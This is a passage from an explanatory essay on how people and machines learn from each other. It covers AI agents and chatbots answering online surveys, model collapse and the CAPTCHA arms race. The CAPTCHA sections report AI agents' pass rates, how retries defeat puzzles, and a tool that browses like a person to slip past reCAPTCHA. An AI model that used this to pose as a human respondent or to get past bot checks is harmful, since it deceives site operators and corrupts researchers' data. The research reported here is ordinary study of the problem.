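Software can also complete a whole survey without a person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint covering 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, detected this in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer elsewhere. The detected responses looked more like those of older scripted bots than of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool. But in another 2026 preprint,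 *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants failed the AI tests, depending on the platform, as did 2.4% of people tested in person. Cost may not limit such software for long, because Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, got freely available models to complete a survey for little more than the price of electricity.

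### Why people let a chatbot answer

Paying by the task rewards speed. The 2023 summary task paid $1 for an estimated four minutes' work, or $15 an hour. Someone who used a chatbot to finish in one minute would earn $60 an hour, if enough tasks were available. Written answers are the obvious part to give a chatbot, because they take the most effort and the chatbot needs only the question.

People seem to use chatbots to answer surveys for reasons beyond money and time. Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users typically spent longer on the survey than the others, about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference could be due to chance. Doubling the survey's length did not increase suspected use. Among the roughly 800 Prolific users whom Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed, the most common reason for using a chatbot was needing help to express a thought, according to *AI-Generated Survey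 Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024). Many also used one when the instructions were unclear. Fatigue may contribute, since 40% of these people had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. About two thirds said they never used a chatbot for written answers, and many of them regarded it as cheating.

Zulkey quotes Janet Xu, one of the researchers, as distinguishing between respondents who ask a chatbot to help phrase an opinion they already hold and those who ask it what people generally think and submit that. The second kind of answer contains little of the respondent's own view and may also be too polite. In surveys from before ChatGPT, people wrote about racial and political groups in more emotional and sometimes dehumanising language, while language models gave more neutral answers to the same questions. A workplace survey full of chatbot answers could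 make it seem that discrimination was not a problem.

### When suspicion falls on honest workers

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers online, 44 had noticed chatbot use. This figure is not an estimate of how common chatbot use is, because some researchers never checked for it and those worried about it were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

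Of the 100 experienced researchers, 38 had collected written answers of this kind to train machine-learning models. Of the 44 who noticed chatbot use, 25 excluded suspect answers, but six kept them in their data without special treatment.

Researchers mostly relied on weak clues. Of the 44, 28 cited an AI-like writing style and 28 cited unusually fast completion, although Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users tended to take longer. Seventeen had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers, and seven had withheld payment.

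If few workers use chatbots, even a fairly accurate test for chatbot use can flag many honest people. Suppose the test flags 90% of workers who use a chatbot and 5% of those who don't. If 80 of 1,000 workers use one, the test flags 72 of them and 46 honest workers, so 39% of the people flagged are honest. If 840 of the 1,000 use one, it flags 756 of them and eight honest workers, so about 1% of the people flagged are honest. A positive result therefore deserves much less confidence on a platform where chatbot use is rare.

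The mistakes may affect some people more than others. People who draft answers in a separate program leave the same paste records as chatbot users. People who write fluently, or whose vocabulary has shifted towards ChatGPT's as some podcasters' apparently did, may sound suspicious. Xu and Malkin had two people judge each answer, and their combined verdict differed from the result of the copying and self-report rules in 17 of 199 cases.

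A wrongful rejection can also affect a worker's eligibility for later tasks. Xu and Malkin required a 98% approval rate on Mechanical Turk, and a worker with 100 approved tasks and no rejections would fall below that after three rejections. Researchers can leave a doubtful answer out of the analysis and still pay for it. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, and Velutharambath and colleagues suggest comparing results with and without the suspect answers.

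### How a rare answer disappears

Models that keep learning from earlier models' output can lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) divide this process into two stages in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In the first, a model loses the rare cases. In the second, its output narrows until it barely resembles the original data.

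A simplified example shows how this happens even when each model learns perfectly. Suppose a survey asks whom people would most like to have dinner with, and 2% name a former teacher. The first model gives that answer exactly 2% of the time. It writes 100 answers, and the second model learns only from those, copying their proportions exactly. If *p* is the probability of the rare answer, then

Chance that 100 new answers contain no former teacher = (1 − p)^100

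The table follows one possible run.

| Model | Probability of "former teacher" | Chance of none in 100 answers | Number that happened to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 13% | 3 |
| Second | 3% | 5% | 1 |
| Third | 1% | 37% | 1 |
| Fourth | 1% | 37% | 0 |
| Fifth | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The answer became more common at first, and in another run it might have lasted much longer. But a model trained on data with no former teachers cannot produce one, so if a single round contains none by chance, they are gone for good. Over many runs, the answer would disappear within two rounds in about 28% of cases, within five rounds in 53% and within ten rounds in 70%. If the process continued indefinitely, the answer would disappear in 98% of runs and become the only answer in the other 2%.

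Larger samples protect an answer that 2% of people give, but there are usually rarer answers that can still be lost. With 10,000 answers per round, an answer that one person in 10,000 gives has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

Real models add errors of their own, because they may be too simple for the data or learn from it imperfectly. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Later models produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, and some errors that the original model would never have made. Performance declined, but only slightly when each round of training included a random 10% of the original text.

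Counting the items in each category may not reveal the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained image models on a mixture of real clothing pictures and the previous model's output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. In a survey, the number of answers filed under "family and friends" could stay level while mentions of former teachers disappeared.

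### Keeping the original human data

Many early experiments on collapse discarded the old data at every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic because new text on the internet adds to the old text rather than replacing it. They trained chains of small language models on short children's stories. Errors on held-out stories grew when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier data.

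They also proved a result for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round replaces the data, every new model adds as much error as the first one had. If the data accumulate, the *i*th round adds at most 1/i² of that amount. The total can never exceed

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64 times the first model's error

A bigger training set alone does not have this effect. If developers discard the original data but let the machine-made set grow by the same amount each round, the contributions shrink only as 1/i, and their sum grows without limit.

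| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace them with a growing machine-made set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | At most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | At most 1.63 |

In the dinner example, keeping the first 100 human answers means that two former teachers always stay in the data, but they can still become very scarce. If no model mentioned one in the next nine rounds, they would be two answers in 1,000, or 0.2% instead of 2%. Some variety can therefore be lost even when total error stays below a limit. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared.

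Other researchers have narrowed the conditions under which keeping human data is enough to prevent collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) finds that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows, and that even accumulating data rules out collapse only under further mathematical conditions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that adding a small, fixed share of human data is not enough and that more is needed than earlier work implied. Even without collapse, a model trained on all the accumulated data can be worse than one trained only on the real data, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025).

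Old human data also cannot supply opinions that people had not yet formed or words that nobody yet used, so developers need new human answers as well. Chatbot use by annotators and respondents does the most damage here. Suppose the fifth model in the dinner example learns from 90 machine answers and ten new human ones. The ten have an 18% chance of including the lost answer, a former teacher. If chatbots that never mention teachers wrote 84% of the supposedly human answers, the chance would fall to about 3%. At Prolific's 8%, the chance would still be 17%. A developer who checked only the records would see ten human answers in each case.

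### When a model's advice shapes its own labels

Machine influence on human labels does not always make the next model worse. *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments* (Jullian Parra, Del Pianta Pérez and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation of a direct loop in which a model improved even though its own advice had influenced some of its training labels.

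Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, employ people called shifters to watch for detector faults. Shifters inspect histograms, which chart how often each measured value occurs, and mark each one normal or faulty. A simulation of this work used 2,000 artificial histograms and a program in place of the shifter. The program switched the correct label 30% of the time, so the simulated shifter was right 70% of the time. A model trained on these labels became more accurate than the simulated shifter.

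In the next version, the shifter also saw the model's answer and its confidence, *p*, and sometimes adopted that answer. The probability of doing so was

0.95 / (1 + e^(−(p − 0.7) / 0.02))

The shifter almost never followed the model when the model's confidence was 60%, followed it about half the time at 70%, and followed it 94% of the time at 80%. Although some of the resulting labels repeated the model's own answers, the model trained on them and still exceeded 70% accuracy.

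It could do so because the shifter's own mistakes were random. If 70 of every 100 similar histograms have the right label, a model that learns to pick the most common label can get nearly all of them right. The model's good advice then improves the shifter's labels too. If the model is right 90% of the time and the shifter follows it 94% of the time, 89% of the labels are correct, compared with 70% from the shifter alone.

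Each round brought new histograms from the simulated detector, and the model influenced only their labels. In model collapse, the model's output replaces the examples, so whatever it omits is missing from the next round. The difference also matters when annotators use chatbots. If a chatbot mislabels a photograph of a distant impala, someone can still relabel it, but if a chatbot writes a survey answer, the project has no record of what the respondent would have said.

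The shifter also kept some independence. If it had always copied the model, its labels would have contained nothing new and the model would have stopped learning. Even when the shifter copies the model 94% of the time, the model's confident mistakes are hard to correct, because the shifter labels independently only 6% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases. Only about 4% of the labels therefore contradict the model's mistake.

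Real shifters may also share misconceptions, which the simulation left out. If most of them mistake the same harmless bump for a fault, a model may exaggerate their error, as the network in Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment did. Jullian Parra and colleagues expect such biases to be the main difficulty in real use. They propose building a reference histogram from what the shifters accept as normal and having detector experts check it regularly.

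## How people try to show that they are not machines

Like websites since the 1990s, survey platforms that screen respondents for chatbot use need a task that people can do easily and programs can't. A task works until programs learn to do it, or until so many people fail it that the site turns away its own customers. The site then has to find another. Each task also helps create the need for the next one, because it shows programmers what their programs still can't do.

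### Puzzles that collected labels

In 1997 the search engine AltaVista added a test to the form where people submitted web addresses, to check that they were human, and spam fell by 95%, according to United Nations University's *CAPTCHAs Losing Ground to AI*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University formalised the idea in 2000 and named it the CAPTCHA, for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

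Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters. As text-reading software improved, designers distorted the letters further, until people struggled to read them too. In research by the Baymard Institute, people failed 8.66% of text puzzles on the first attempt, and nearly 30% when the answers were case-sensitive.

reCAPTCHA, which Carnegie Mellon researchers launched in 2007, turned this effort into labelling work. Its puzzles used words from scanned books and newspapers that software could not read reliably:

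1. Two programs read the same scan. If they disagreed about a word, it went into a puzzle.
2. The visitor saw that word beside another whose answer the system already knew, and had to type both.
3. If the visitor got the known word right, the site let them in and counted their reading of the unknown word as one vote. Each program's reading counted as half a vote.
4. Once a reading had 2.5 votes, the system accepted it as the label.

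Suppose one program reads a word as "morning" and the other reads it as "moming". If two visitors type "morning", the system accepts that reading, because each visitor counts as one vote and the program that agrees with them counts as half a vote. The known word is a gold-standard item, and the visitors are annotators who get only access to the website in return.

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009. It later asked visitors to type house numbers from Street View photographs, and then to pick out the squares of a picture that contained buses or traffic lights. Google said the answers helped it annotate images and build data sets for machine learning, though it is not public how much they contributed to any particular product. In 2014 it reported that its program for reading house numbers could also read reCAPTCHA's hardest distorted text with more than 99% accuracy. Visitors had been labelling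 the same kind of image that the program learned to read, so they may have helped make their own test obsolete. This was only half of a learning loop, because visitors learned nothing from the program and its progress affected them mainly by changing the puzzles they were given next.

### How often people and machines pass

Picture grids lasted longer than distorted text. By 2016, researchers could solve reCAPTCHA's grids with software about 70% of the time, according to Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) reached 100% with an image-recognition model, which needed about as many challenges as people did to pass.

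Success still depends on the type of puzzle. *MCA-Bench* (2025) trained a fairly small open model on 20 types and compared it with people. The table gives pass rates for some of these types.

| Puzzle | People | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted word | 84% | 98.5% |
| Choosing squares in a 3 × 3 grid | 88% | 96% |
| Recognising a geometric shape | 98% | 96% |
| Sum written in distorted characters | 98.5% | 69.5% |
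| Finding inverted letters | 94% | 52% |
| Classic distorted characters | 92% | 32% |

The model did better than people on the two best-known formats but failed two thirds of the classic character puzzles. Its weaknesses don't follow any obvious order of difficulty, and more training might remove them.

Puzzles that require several actions, such as dragging pieces into place, were harder for general-purpose models. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested browser-controlling agents on 20 modern types of CAPTCHA. People solved 93.3% and the best agent solved 40%. The test left out distorted text and simple picture sorting because the paper treats these as already within reach of basic programs.

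A 40% pass rate is less reassuring for a website than it looks, because a program can try again. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then

Chance of passing at least once in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 40%, a program gets through within five attempts 92% of the time. The puzzle therefore protects the site only if the site also limits attempts or makes them expensive. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, similarly argues for keeping puzzles because they slow attackers and raise their costs.

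The gap has since narrowed. In *HLL* (2026), a benchmark of ten kinds of interactive puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score but still made errors when it had to select icons in order or rearrange a board. On pages with added distractions, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle of five kinds and between 22% and 64% of each of the other five, for an average of 70.4%. Newer models have overtaken both, so these scores are better treated as a minimum. An attacker also doesn't need a general-purpose model. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that a small model trained for the task had a pass rate 9.4% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on puzzles modelled on those of 2,095 real websites.

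Speed can matter as much as skill in passing a CAPTCHA. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed reCAPTCHA's grids 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse, largely because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out.

### From the answer to the way of answering

Many websites no longer set a puzzle. According to Live Science, newer services such as reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile check the visitor's device, cookies, internet address and movements around the page. Plesner and colleagues found that even the older reCAPTCHA relied heavily on cookies and browsing history. They had to keep changing their internet address because the system gave harder puzzles to addresses that solved too many, or blocked them.

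Behaviour still distinguishes some machines from people. *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* describes an experiment in which people and agents did 30 tasks. Agents whose answers closely matched people's did not necessarily reach them in a similar way, and across the tasks, similarity in answers was uncorrelated with similarity in process. The researchers propose a "Process Turing Test", which a machine would pass only by working as a person does.

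Machines can imitate that mark too. In 2026 Ng Chong of United Nations University told Live Science that he had built a tool that browsed like a person and sometimes got past reCAPTCHA without seeing a grid. When a grid did appear, the tool usually needed only a few tries. Recordings of how people move a mouse could become training data, just as their readings of blurred words did. Background checks spare blind visitors a picture puzzle, but people who delete cookies or hide their internet address for privacy give the system less evidence that they are human.

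### Are people giving up the em dash?

Writers can't prove they are human by ticking a checkbox, so readers look for signs of a machine in the text. The most notorious is the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that his team had added more em dashes because users liked them. If so, people's preferences led a model to use the dash more, though a podcast remark is weaker evidence than a training record.

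Some writers say they have changed their style to avoid being taken for machines. Lia Erisson, a student, writes in McGill Office for Science and Society's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?* that she gave up dashes, semicolons, groups of three and runs of long sentences because she feared a detector would flag her. The journalist Alex Mahadevan says in Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that he now thinks about readers' suspicions whenever he uses a dash. But Miranda (2026), in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint*, refuses to give up dashes, which he learned to use from a writing manual long before ChatGPT. These personal accounts cannot show how many people have done the same.

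Large counts suggest that overall use of the dash is rising, although Erisson believes it is falling. Czuma (2026) examined medical preprints on the server medRxiv in *em—ergence of the em—dash* and press releases from members of the US Congress in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled web pages for the Pew Research Center, and Brewster (2026) counted dashes in 1,276 essays on the newsletter site Substack. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed 44 years of papers from CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers.

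| Text | What the researchers counted | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical preprints | Discussion sections with an em dash | 4.2% (before ChatGPT) | 20.9% (early 2026) |
| Congressional press releases | Releases with an unspaced em dash in the prose | About 13% (2021–2023) | 24.8% (2025) |
| English web pages | Em dashes per 10,000 words | 5.8 (early 2023) | 11.2 (early 2026) |
| Substack essays | Em dashes per 1,000 words | About 1 (before ChatGPT) | Nearly 5 (early 2026) |
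| CHI papers | Dashes between words, per 1,000 words | 1.2 (2025) | 2.1 (2026) |

Some of these figures are less reliable. The CHI increase rests on one year's papers. In the congressional study, a check for dashes left over from the releases' standard headings did not meet the limit Czuma had set in advance, so he calls the result exploratory, though later checks suggested that the headings did not cause the rise. Still, five very different collections show an increase, and none shows a decrease.

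Many people may have dropped the dash without it showing in the counts. Only 4.2% of the earlier preprints had one in the discussion section. If all of those writers had given it up, the overall share would have fallen by about four percentage points, and a much larger number of new dashes, probably from chatbots, would have hidden the drop. A better test would follow people who used dashes regularly before ChatGPT. Czuma did something similar with 262 congressional offices and found that three quarters used the dash more after ChatGPT's release. But an office's staff changes, and the study does not separate regular dash users from those who never used them.

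The evidence on stock phrases is more mixed. On web pages published since ChatGPT's release, a set of words typical of AI fell from 28.2 to 26.0 per 10,000 words between the second half of 2025 and early 2026, and constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" fell from 2.7 to 2.4. At CHI, "intricate", "realm" and "showcase" rose and fell along with "delve", but "underscore" rose from 0.12 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026.

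Kosch and colleagues think that the models changed, not that authors started avoiding the words. The persistence of "underscore" supports them, because it was also widely known as a chatbot's word and a cautious author would have dropped it too. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) used a measure based on how predictable text is to a language model, and found that writing shifted towards machine-like patterns in early 2023 and partly back by 2024. It instead attributes the reversal to "active stylistic avoidance", but it did not observe writers doing this, and a change in the models could produce the same result.

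### What readers and detectors take for AI

It makes sense to avoid a mark of AI writing only if readers use that mark to judge who wrote a text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) cites several controlled studies in which untrained readers did little better than chance at telling AI text from human text, although some did better under certain conditions. But in the paper's own survey of 74 school and university students in Vermont, more than 90% thought they could tell at least sometimes.

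The students gave contradictory reasons. Some associated AI with flowery language and long sentences, others with plain words and short ones. Some looked for mistakes, and others became suspicious when there were none. Many thought that AI sounded neutral and had no opinions. The researchers also collected 11,882 warnings about suspected AI text from Wikipedia's editors, who more often objected to promotional or enthusiastic writing. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often react to writing that seems wrong for its setting. People expect opinions from a student chatting with a friend, but they expect an encyclopedia to be neutral.

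Wikipedia editors learn from one another what to suspect. They add features they notice to a shared page of signs of AI text, and other editors cite that page when they place a warning on an article. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of explanations for these warnings that named a feature of the text fell from about 80% to under 20%. Editors increasingly just linked to the page of signs or to a noticeboard for suspected AI text. Three editors placed 70% of the warnings, but others took up the same practice about two months later. The researchers did not check whether the warnings were right.

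Detection software does better than untrained readers on ordinary text. The detector that Bestvater and colleagues used flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most of those were presumably false alarms. By 2026 it was flagging about 9%. A 1% error rate is low enough for estimating a trend across the web, but a detector with that rate would still wrongly flag ten of every 1,000 essays that people wrote themselves.

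Detectors can misclassify human writing much more often for particular groups. Morgenstern and colleagues describe a test of 14 detectors that were 96% accurate on human writing in English, but only 76% accurate on text that people had written in another language and software had translated. Machine translation leaves its own traces, so this result doesn't measure the error rate for people who write in a second language unaided. A Stanford-led study tested that case more directly and found that seven detectors repeatedly misclassified essays by non-native speakers but did better with those by native speakers, according to The Pan-African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial*. Newer detectors may have improved. The difficulty is that many detectors check for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often use safe phrases they were taught.

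### Accusations and schooled English

It is hard to say how many people are falsely accused of using AI, because most disputes end without proof either way. Bryan Vance, who writes a newsletter about saving money, told 99% Invisible that a Reddit user had accused him of using ChatGPT, citing his "extra long em dashes". In Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), a pupil in Trinidad says that her school runs assignments through an AI checker and treats near-perfect work as machine-written. She adds deliberate errors to make her work look human, and loses marks for them. This is a secondhand anecdote that reached the journalist through a friend.

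Critics accused the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir of using AI for the story that won the Caribbean section of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which he denies. They pointed partly to its dashes. Global Voices counted about 28 in 3,385 words, or roughly eight per 1,000. That rate is well above the average for Substack essays in 2026, but the average is weak evidence about one fiction writer. The magazine Granta, which published the story, asked the chatbot Claude about it, and Claude answered that a person had almost certainly not written it unaided. Critics also ran the story through a detector. Neither result proves who wrote the story, and the prize's organisers said they had to rely on trust until a dependable test existed.

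Kenyan writers also complain that chatbots write like them, which makes their own work sound machine-written. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, Marcus Olang recalls sending a proposal and being asked to rewrite it with "a more human touch". He traces his style to the composition paper in Kenya's primary-school leaving exam, which could decide a child's choice of secondary school. Pupils learned to open with a proverb, replace "walked" with "strode purposefully", link every paragraph and return to the proverb at the end. Teachers read the best past compositions aloud as models, which Olang compares to training data.

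He attributes this style to the formal English of the British Empire, which survived in Kenyan schools and offices as a sign of education. In his view, language models learned a similar style from the large amount of formal writing they were trained on. His explanation doesn't depend on raters, unlike the theory that African raters gave ChatGPT the word "delve". It is plausible, but it is one writer's account of his own education. Comparing Kenyan exam compositions from before 2022 with chatbot essays on the same topics, and with British and American school essays, would show how close the resemblance is.

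An employer who asks Olang to sound more human is asking him to depart from the standard his teachers set long before the chatbot existed. The Pan-African Review makes a similar point about international students, who must master standard English to get into university, where that mastery may then look suspicious.

### What people call distinctively human

Progress in AI may also change which abilities people think of as human. In *The AI Effect*, Santoro and Monin (2023) report five studies with 5,111 participants. They first divided 20 human attributes into those that people thought AI shared, such as using language or logic, and those that seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs.

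In the main test, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, those who read about AI rated distinctive attributes, such as morality and relationships, as more essential. This is good evidence that reading about AI changed the ratings, but the test measured them only a few minutes after people read one article. It also doesn't show that anyone became more moral or sociable.

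People who meet a humanlike machine may instead think less of other people. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when a machine showed social and emotional abilities, participants attributed a humanlike mind to it, and their opinion of actual people fell towards their opinion of the machine. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes one experiment in which participants watched a robot dance with apparent emotion and then rated people as more mechanical or animal-like. The effect reversed when the researchers said the robot also had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision.

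The results are compatible if people distinguish themselves more strongly from machines that seem clearly different from them than from machines that seem similar. The article about AI presented it as a rival category, while the dancing robot looked like a poorer version of a person. Nobody has tested this explanation across both studies, which addressed different questions. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* adds only a correlation between experience with AI and a sense of belonging to humanity.

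Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will get used to AI's advances or keep finding new ways to distinguish themselves from it. If people do keep finding them, personality could stop working as a distinction, as the ability to read distorted text did, because chatbots already have recognisable manners. Defining humanity as whatever machines still cannot do would leave a narrower definition each time machines gained an ability.

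### When a difference is worth keeping

When people set themselves apart from a machine, the difference is useful if it carries information that the machine lacks. Gravity Spy's volunteers helped the classifier by rejecting its false Whistles, and a survey respondent who names a former teacher adds an answer that a chatbot might never give. Taking the dashes out of an essay adds no such information, and a chatbot can do it too. FIU News' *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made its models better at obeying an instruction to leave dashes out. People who want to hide their use of AI can therefore remove dashes easily, while honest writers who like them remain under suspicion.

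If thousands of students avoid semicolons and long sentences because they fear an AI detector will flag their work, their writing becomes more alike. Some of the students in Vermont would also take the short sentences as a sign of AI.

It is also unclear how much variety is at risk. In papers from the CHI conference, vocabulary within each paper became more varied after 2023, by 18.9% on one measure, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper rose slightly from 2021, before ChatGPT, but was back to its earlier level by 2026. These results suggest that researchers don't need to write oddly to keep their prose from becoming uniform, though they cover only published papers from one field, and models may have supplied some of the extra vocabulary.

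Where authorship matters, as in an exam or a book contract, evidence of how someone worked is more useful than a list of suspicious words. Miranda suggests comparing a text with the writer's earlier work, and The Pan-African Review recommends that publishers examine drafts, research files and revisions before deciding. Jarrel de Matas, who teaches at the University of Texas Medical Branch, told Global Voices that some medical residents' presentations were weaker than their written reports, and that people who can explain and defend their work probably wrote it.

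This is the same change websites made when they stopped relying on the puzzle and began watching the visitor, and it has similar weaknesses. A person can defend an argument that a chatbot drafted, and an honest author may have kept no drafts or may work in an unusual way. Nazir says that his health prevents him from typing at a desk, so he dictates his stories to speech-recognition software and edits them very little by keyboard. His keystroke log could look much like that of someone who pasted in a chatbot's text.

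## Competing accounts of what the two sides learn from each other

The "Turing test" in CAPTCHA's full name goes back to a 1950 paper in which the mathematician Alan Turing asked how well a machine could pass for a person. In the same paper he proposed teaching a machine as one would teach a child. Writers in sociology, education and AI research have since given other accounts of the exchange between people and machines, and they disagree about whether the teachers change too and how the exchange affects human variety.

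### Turing's test and Turing's pupil

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

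The game favours people, because a machine could think in its own way and still lose. A man pretending to be a machine would likewise give himself away at once by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic. Turing called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did pass. He assumed the machine's best strategy was to answer as a person naturally would. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low. The pupil in Trinidad who adds errors to her homework also relies on mistakes seeming human.

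Turing proposed teaching a machine because writing its whole program by hand would take too long. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would need fifty years to finish, provided they threw nothing away. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, like a child's mind, and educating it. The experimenter would teach one "child machine", see how well it learned, then try an altered version. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments would make it less likely.

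Turing also saw the limit of teaching by reward and punishment alone. Each reward or punishment conveys at most one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. The same is true in preference training when a rater chooses between two replies, so a hundred thousand choices carry at most as much information as 12,500 characters of plain text, a few pages of a book. Raters can change a model's habits with that, but most of its knowledge has to come from elsewhere, mainly the text on which developers first train it. Turing also wanted another channel, but he had in mind a symbolic language for giving the machine orders.

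Turing predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, as OpenAI was when it had to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. His proposal describes the people less well. His experimenter judges one machine after another and does not change, whereas the participants in Treiman and colleagues' ultimatum games became stricter about fairness because they thought they were teaching an AI.

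### Whether a machine can depart from its lessons

Plotnitsky (2026), in *Deviation Games*, argues that imitation leaves out the creative part of thinking. The essay appears in *Learning Under Algorithmic Conditions*, edited by de Freitas, Curinga and colleagues (2026). Plotnitsky defines a deviation game as one in which someone departs from existing patterns in a way that no program determines. He draws on the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who describe desire as continually finding new directions instead of repeating one pattern. He conjectures that a machine that cannot desire or dream can vary what it has learned but cannot deviate from it.

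Plotnitsky's main example is Niels Henrik Abel, who changed the kinds of questions mathematicians asked in the early nineteenth century. He quotes the mathematician Mikhail Gromov, who thinks education destroys potential Abels because it has to make people conform as well as give them freedom. On this view, schools were already reducing variety before anyone used a chatbot. Marcus Olang's account of learning to open every composition with a proverb fits this view well. But Plotnitsky concedes that Carl Friedrich Gauss and Bernhard Riemann had fairly conventional educations, so conventional schooling does not always prevent deviation.

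Plotnitsky's conjecture about machines looks weaker now that AI systems have begun to settle long-open problems in mathematics. He could reply that answering someone else's question differs from inventing a concept, as Abel did. That is reasonable, but if anything a program produces counts as programmed, no result could prove him wrong. AlphaZero, which had no human games to imitate, is also an awkward case for him. A machine may, without desiring anything, reach something new by following its rules where people would not have followed them.

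### Learning among other people

Turing joked that his child machine would need private lessons because the other children at school would make too much fun of it. Lev Vygotsky, the psychologist behind Gravity Spy's levels, considered other children part of a child's education, since a child does many things with other people before doing them alone. *What Kind of Learning Is Machine Learning?* (Reigeluth and Castelle, 2020) approaches machine learning as social learning in Vygotsky's sense. If this is right, a classifier's skill cannot be understood apart from the annotators who corrected it and the people who use its answers.

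History gives some support to a social reading. Reigeluth (2023), in *Play It Again*, recalls that the first "computers" were people, often women, who each carried out part of a long calculation. In revolutionary France, Gaspard de Prony divided the work of producing logarithm tables into simple steps, as Adam Smith had described for factory work. People had to learn to calculate mechanically before Charles Babbage could try to build machines that copied them.

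The founders of Julie Desk did something similar when they answered emails the way they wanted their future program to answer them. The history fits picture labelling less well, because nobody broke the recognition of a gazelle into steps for annotators to follow. Annotators supply only the label, and the model learns during training how to get from the picture to that label.

Reigeluth also objects to judging machine learning only as automation, which aims for a machine that works alone and never errs. He prefers to think of it as play, whose outcome is partly unpredictable. Play can open up possibilities or close them down, so he expects some systems to increase variety and others to reduce it. Professional Go may have become more varied after AlphaGo, although players who memorise a program's openings are also playing more like one another.

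Some researchers who study human learning reject the comparison between human and machine learning. They argue that people learn as agents who take part in shared practices, that algorithms do not, and that the word "learning" misleads the public about what algorithms do. De Freitas and colleagues blame Turing for some of the confusion because he compared building intelligent machines to education. They add that machine learning has revived the behaviourism of Ivan Pavlov and B. F. Skinner, which explains learning by stimulus and response, despite decades of research on the social side of learning.

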